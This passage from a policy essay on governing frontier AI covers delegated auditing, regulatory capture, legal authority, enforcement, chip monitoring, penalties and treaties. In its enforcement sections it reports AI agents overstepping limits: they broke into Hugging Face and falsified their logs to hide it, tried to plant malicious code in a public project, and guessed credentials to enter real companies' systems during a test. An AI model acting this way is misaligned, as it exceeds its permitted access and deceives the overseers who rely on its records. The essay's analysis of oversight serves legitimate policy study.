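A regulator without enough staff can let companies or private auditors do part of its work. The FAA has long done this. Boeing, for example, employs engineers who approve parts of its airplanes on the agency's behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work it delegates.

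The savings came with a conflict of interest. A House committee investigating the 737 MAX crashes found that some of these engineers had known about problems and not told the FAA. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which engineers could do this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019, and it returned part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

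Delegating to AI developers would be riskier than delegating to Boeing, because nobody can yet check a developer's claims about deception as reliably as an FAA engineer can check Boeing's calculation by repeating it.

Private auditors from outside the company, like the verifiers in the Frontier Act, are a better choice, but they can still be too lenient if the company chooses and pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, they assigned the auditor at random, paid the auditor from a common fund, and had someone else recheck a sample of the readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

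An AI law could copy all three changes, though a recheck would settle less about deception than it does about smoke.

### Making capture harder

Fees could fund an authority without making it depend on a particular company. An annual levy based on each large developer's AI spending would do this better than a charge for each application, because the authority would not earn more by attracting applicants. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of spending would raise $100 million, which would pay for thirty reviews and leave more than half for research and computing.

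Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, deadlines may make officials decide before they are ready. To reduce this risk, an AI authority could allow itself one extension, with published reasons.

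Rotation means that no examiner or auditor handles the same company for years. It would be harder in AI than in banking, because few people can test a frontier model well and many of them have worked for one of the developers. A ban on hiring developers' former employees would leave the authority with hardly any candidates. It seems more practical to bar examiners from reviewing a former employer for two years and from holding shares in any developer.

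Publishing the authority's decisions would expose both regulatory capture and excessive caution. The authority could report how long each review took, why it refused a model, and what happened to the models it approved, while withholding genuine trade secrets and instructions for attacks. When a foreign company releases a model similar to one the authority refused, officials could check whether the feared harm occurred. The American center's reports are still secret, which prevents this kind of scrutiny.

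Officials who write rules before they understand the technology can invite capture, because only the companies will know enough to suggest the details. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mostly with broad principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. They would make the law more detailed as people learn what works. They assume that a regulator can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate before knowing enough to prescribe them.

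A law could already require two people to approve any transfer of model weights. For deception, it might only require the developer to show that it has taken reasonable precautions. But "reasonable" gives officials discretion, which they can use to favor friends. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles like this give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce than specific rules. An authority with a $15 million budget could probably enforce the two-person rule but not the reasonable-precautions requirement, so their approach depends on the budget growing first.

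### What the government can do without a new law

In a memo on existing federal powers, LawAI concludes that the government could not use them to create a full licensing system for AI, but could create parts of one. The memo predates the Trump administration, but two of the laws LawAI considered most promising still matter.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct parts of industry for national defense. Biden's 2023 order used it to demand reports on training runs. In theory, the government could also use it to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, which would work like a license. LawAI thought this unlikely, since no president had used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War. The Act can also protect companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements the president has approved, such as one to slow the growth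 of training runs. When LawAI wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so using these powers now would depend on a later renewal.

The other is export control, the power Commerce used against Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national could use Mythos or Fable, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

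Commerce relied on its powers to control emerging technologies and to keep products from foreign military intelligence services. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. The restrictions ended before any court ruled on whether such access counts as one.

Export control is also weakest for models whose weights are openly released, which is where prior permission matters most. LawAI explains that the rules generally don't cover software already available to the public without restrictions. The government could therefore stop Anthropic from selling access to a model on its own servers, but would have much more trouble with a developer that gives its weights away.

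A lasting approval system needs legislation from Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance. They also think ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. A statute could let the authority issue temporary rules at once and take public comments afterward.

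### Is a model speech?

Suppose the drug-discovery developer wants to publish a paper on its training method, release the weights and sell access to the agent. The First Amendment might treat these three acts differently. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights, which are numbers that computers use but people don't read. It probably also protects what people write with a model's help, although the model has no speech rights of its own.

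The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing an encryption program. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that source code is speech. The case never produced a binding precedent on appeal, so a developer challenging a licensing law could cite it, but courts wouldn't have to follow it.

If a court treated a model's release as speech, requiring approval would be a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect the courts to allow it anyway if the procedure is fair. That standard could be demanding. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system and required censors to decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a judge, and prove that the film was unprotected. Applied to AI, those conditions would make a six-month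 review hard to defend and shift the burden of proof from the developer to the authority. Model approval would then look much more like a power to stop releases. Later decisions have been less strict about licenses that don't depend on the content of speech, so the authority should base its refusals on what a model can do.

Scope permits raise a similar problem. A permit that lists the topics a chatbot may discuss comes much closer to censorship than one that restricts what an agent does, such as by denying it the firewall password, and a court would probably scrutinize it more closely.

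Restrictions on research would face the most trouble. Mark and Scher say that a law allowing officials to classify AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional, and that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A faster training method might contribute to a catastrophe in several years, but that threat would be hard to call immediate. Scher also co-wrote the international agreement that would restrict research into better algorithms, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

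### The votes in Congress

In the Congress elected in November 2026, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so it would need four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes, and names the Republican senators Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among those who have pushed for action.

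Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. They might need more, since some moderate Democrats could oppose a strict bill. Wiblin wants a strong law, but he expects getting two-thirds today would be very hard or would require rules too weak to be useful.

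President Trump might also sign a bill, though he has objected to anything that could slow the industry. One on stolen model weights or incident reports would be easier for him to accept than one requiring a license. Congress first has to choose which ideas go into a final bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on that or on whether federal rules should override the states'.

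Congress could fund the center sooner. Wiblin suggests putting the money in a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. Members wouldn't have to agree on permits, ceilings or audits, and the center could use the money to hire testers and start work on better tests. The government could still ignore the testers' advice, and the center would still need a director.

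## How would violations be found and punished?

Even an authority with enough staff and a director can punish only the violations it learns about. Some are hard to hide. The hypothetical developer's training run occupies 100,000 chips for seventy days and draws roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Others, such as a laboratory giving its drug-discovery agent a firewall password, leave almost nothing for an outsider to notice.

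| Violation | Lever | What an outsider could see | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without permission | License, model approval | A company with no license buys or rents thousands of chips | Chip sales and cloud records, electricity use, employees |
| Training above the limit | Ceiling | A data center runs for longer than the reported training needs | Meters, inspectors, a rerun of part of the training |
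| Use outside the permitted scope | Permit with a scope limit | Usually nothing | Records of the tools and accounts the agent used |
| A false safety report | Model approval, duties on the company | A report that looks like an honest one | Internal test results, an auditor who repeats the tests, a whistleblower |
| A regulated use without the required safeguards | Regulation of uses | Similar complaints from several people | The provider's technical file, trials with invented job applicants |
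| Harm to someone else | Liability | The damage | A lawsuit in which the victim obtains the developer's documents |

### Where the evidence comes from

Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so they know who rented how many chips and for how long. A bill for 168 million H100-hours is consistent with a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't show whether the customer trained one model, trained a hundred, or ran an existing one. A company with its own data center has no such bill, so officials would need records of chip sales and electricity use instead.

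Officials who enforce a scope permit rely mainly on the agent's logs, which an agent may try to falsify. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity this way, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This gives officials another reason to get some records directly from the cloud provider or the laboratory's network, where the agent can't alter them.

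Lawsuits can uncover emails and test results that a company would never publish. They usually start after the damage, however, and a settlement may keep the documents secret. Employees can speak up earlier. If *n* people know about a violation and each independently has a probability *r* of reporting it, then

Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With ten people, it is under 10 percent. These numbers are rough because real employees influence each other, but whistleblowers are clearly more likely to expose a secret training run than one manager's misuse of an agent.

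The EU opened several reporting channels when enforcement began in August. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The general complaints tool requires a name and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build on someone else's model have their own channel for complaints about those duties. A business attacked by an AI agent may fit none of these channels, although it could be the first to know of a violation.

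### Watching use and watching hardware

Officials can enforce a ceiling mainly by watching hardware, because large training runs need many chips for weeks. For a scope permit, they have to watch what people do with the model, because permitted and forbidden uses can run on the same servers. If the twenty laboratories together run 5,000 experiments a year and the agent uses a tool fifty times in each, monitors have 250,000 tool calls a year to check, any one of which might open the firewall.

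Software can check every call against the permit's list, so the number of calls is manageable. The loss of privacy is harder to avoid, since the same records show which molecules each laboratory is working on. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

A lower ceiling means that smaller clusters of chips have to be monitored. A developer training for a year on H100s at half their peak speed would need about 64,000 chips to reach Aguirre's cap, but only 64 to reach the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services can probably find data centers with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A low ceiling therefore leaves more room for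 error about when models become dangerous, but is much harder to enforce.

### How the Institute would inspect

The Institute's draft would require countries to declare even small clusters. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. The country would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

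Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. China's chip industry is a growing exception.

Inspectors could use cameras inside the data centers and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check. If inspectors couldn't verify how a cluster was being used, its owner would have to switch it off.

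When a country suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's order. Each country can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the council must agree unanimously, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious but wouldn't prove a violation. The two countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

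Functions built into the chips could replace some of these visits.

| Function | What it would do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Report roughly where a chip is | Nvidia described optional software in December 2025, which owners can decline to install |
| Metering | Record how much computation a chip performs, and perhaps what kind | Cloud providers keep ordinary usage records; a meter that a rival government could trust is still a design |
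| Limits on connection | Stop chips from working together on a large training run | Slow network cables already do this; a secure limit inside the chip is still a design |
| Expiring license | Stop a chip that lacks current authorization | A design |

The limit on connection speed works because, with 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Slow cables therefore let a company serve customers but not train a large new model. An inspector still has to check that nobody has replaced the cables with faster ones.

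Scher and colleagues expect that developing chip functions secure against a competent government will take another two to five years, though less secure versions might take only months. They hope that chips already being tracked could be retrofitted in one to two years. A treaty signed now would therefore depend on in-person inspections.

### The gap in Europe's reporting duty

Inspectors looking for illegal training runs might not notice an agent breaking into another company's computers. The EU relies on developers to report such events. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but defines these mainly by their results, including deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights.

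An agent can escape a test, enter a stranger's server and leave without causing any of these harms. In AISI's exercise, for example, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and only the maintainer's refusal stopped it. Under a definition based on harm, a developer's duty to report such an attempt can depend on whether it succeeded.

Lawyers and commentators disagree even about whether the breach at Hugging Face had to be reported. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report. Hennis writes for a company that sells compliance training, so Herbosch's view, published in the legal publication Lawfare, probably deserves more weight. Either way, a company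 could plausibly decide it had nothing to report.

It is also uncertain how the rules apply to testing before release. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. By October, the laboratory incidents had become the first test of the new enforcement powers, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

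The EU's code of practice partly fills the gap by asking developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the code is voluntary, and Meta hasn't signed it. It would be better to require a report whenever an AI system enters someone else's computers without permission or escapes a test environment, even if it does no damage. Reporting also depends on the developer noticing the event. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

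### What a violation costs

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if

G > d × P

where *G* is what it gains, *d* is the chance that the government catches and punishes it, and *P* is the penalty.

A company with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in about $192 million a day. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, but its sources were unnamed, so the figure is uncertain. The minimum fine in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, $1 million a day, is about 0.5 percent of such a company's daily revenue. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For this company, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, or about eleven days of revenue.

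If the company has a one-in-five chance of paying the full European fine, its expected cost is $420 million. Suppose it can gain $1 billion by skipping a required review and releasing a model three months early. The table shows how likely punishment has to be to make the violation unprofitable.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | Even certain punishment is not enough |
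| 3 percent of annual revenue | $2.1 billion | 48 percent |
| 30 days without permission to sell | About $5.8 billion in revenue | 17 percent |
| Dissolution of a company worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.1 percent |

The third row somewhat overstates the loss, because a company that stops selling saves some costs. A suspension in Europe would also affect only European sales. The European fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so if a company's revenue triples in a year, a 3 percent fine equals 1 percent of its current revenue.

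The threat of losing permission can therefore deter a company even when the chance of detection is far too low for a fine to do so. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. He expects the EU to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year of enforcement.

The table leaves out prison because the company wouldn't serve the sentence. This gives prison an advantage over fines, since shareholders may pay a fine for a decision that earned an executive a bonus, but they can't serve a 20-year sentence for her. But prosecutors have to prove her guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which is easier if she ordered an unlicensed training run than if she signed a safety report based on ambiguous tests.

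### Penalties too severe to use

Dissolution would deter violations as well as the table suggests only if the company believed that the government would impose it. Suppose the government detects half of all violations. If it imposes the $2.1 billion fine in 80 percent of those cases, the expected cost of a violation is $840 million. If it instead dissolves the company in one out of 2,000 detected cases, the expected cost is $250 million, even though the penalty is much larger.

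A government has good reasons to hesitate. Hospitals and ministries may depend on the company's models, and thousands of employees who did nothing wrong would lose their jobs. Mistakes would also be hard to correct. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, and little of it remained when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Foreign pressure can discourage even ordinary fines. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports these remarks alongside a letter from researchers and campaigners urging the Commission to use its new powers. The Commission now has to decide, under the same pressure, whether to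 fine American AI companies.

Severe penalties also make people hide evidence. A company that could face dissolution for an escaped agent has a strong reason to avoid examining its own logs closely. Aviation regulators deal with this by treating mistakes differently from concealment. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA program can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for companies that report incidents quickly, suspend permission after repeated failures, and keep prison and dissolution for deliberate concealment or banned training.

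### Published weights and developers abroad

None of these penalties can recall published weights, and most of them are hard to impose on a developer in another country.

| Lever | After someone publishes the weights | Against a developer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Permit with a scope limit | Binds known businesses and cloud providers, but hardly anyone with a private server | Binds local customers |
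| License | Can punish the publisher, but not affect the copies | Can keep the developer out of the local market |
| Model approval | Too late for this model | Can block local sales, but not downloads |
| Ceiling | Can limit further training if officials watch the hardware | Needs chip controls or a treaty |
| Duties on the company | The publisher can report what it knows, which may be little | Apply if the developer does business locally |
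| Regulation of uses | Binds anyone who puts the model to a regulated use | Binds local users |
| Liability | Victims can sue the publisher or user, if they can identify them | Courts can reach local assets, and sometimes foreign ones |

Running a copy takes little hardware. If the hypothetical model has 500 billion parameters and stores each in one byte, its weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one standard server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory. That server is half the size of the smallest cluster the Institute's inspectors would monitor, so hardware monitoring designed to catch training runs would miss it.

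Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They would instead prohibit further training above 10²³ operations. But 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep without monitoring, would reach that limit in about five months. Governments can still ask cloud providers and download sites to remove a dangerous model. This would keep the model from many casual users, but not from a criminal who had already saved a copy.

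A developer abroad is easier to influence if it wants something from the country making the rules. If a developer breaks the AI Act, the EU can deny it access to the European market, but this matters little to a company with no European customers. The United States can restrict access to the chips that foreign developers need.

On November 19, a new American rule extended export controls to computing power that foreign companies rent. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule should stop these companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard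 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

If a data center won't explain how it checks its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Chips already installed abroad may need a new authorization if their owner starts renting them to such a company (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

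These controls have large gaps. In a year, 750 H100s at half speed can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to exceed the EU's threshold without an American license. A company might also rent from several data centers, although the rule adds up sites that operate as one pool. The bureau's legal authority for all of this is unclear, because it used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The rule also formally removes an earlier control on exporting model weights, which the government had said it would not enforce.

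Chip controls weaken as other countries learn to make their own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could buy under license, because China was trying to build its own. He thinks China is "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Even if he is right, the United States is using the controls to protect its lead, so a Chinese developer can't get better chips by making its models safer.

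### What a treaty could add

A treaty could apply the same safety rules to developers in several countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would allow development above a compute threshold to continue only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

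This gives up less than the Institute's ban, because a developer with good evidence could continue. But it relies on tests that the institutes don't fully trust. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also cite a proposal for tests with results clear enough to persuade policymakers, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. A government would need evidence of that quality before agreeing to stop its own leading company because of a foreign auditor's findings.

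Punishing a country is harder than punishing a company. Under the Institute's draft, members would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could eventually act to disrupt a dangerous project. They would also generally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, but that threat is much weaker against a country that can make its own chips than against one that needs to import them.

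The United States and China have agreed to much less. In September they announced a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The announcement didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. If Washington copied the EU's definition of a serious incident, it might never hear about some incidents that Beijing would want to know about.

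Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterward he said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has said both leaders want regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Nothing the two governments have announced would limit a training run or let either country inspect the other's data centers.
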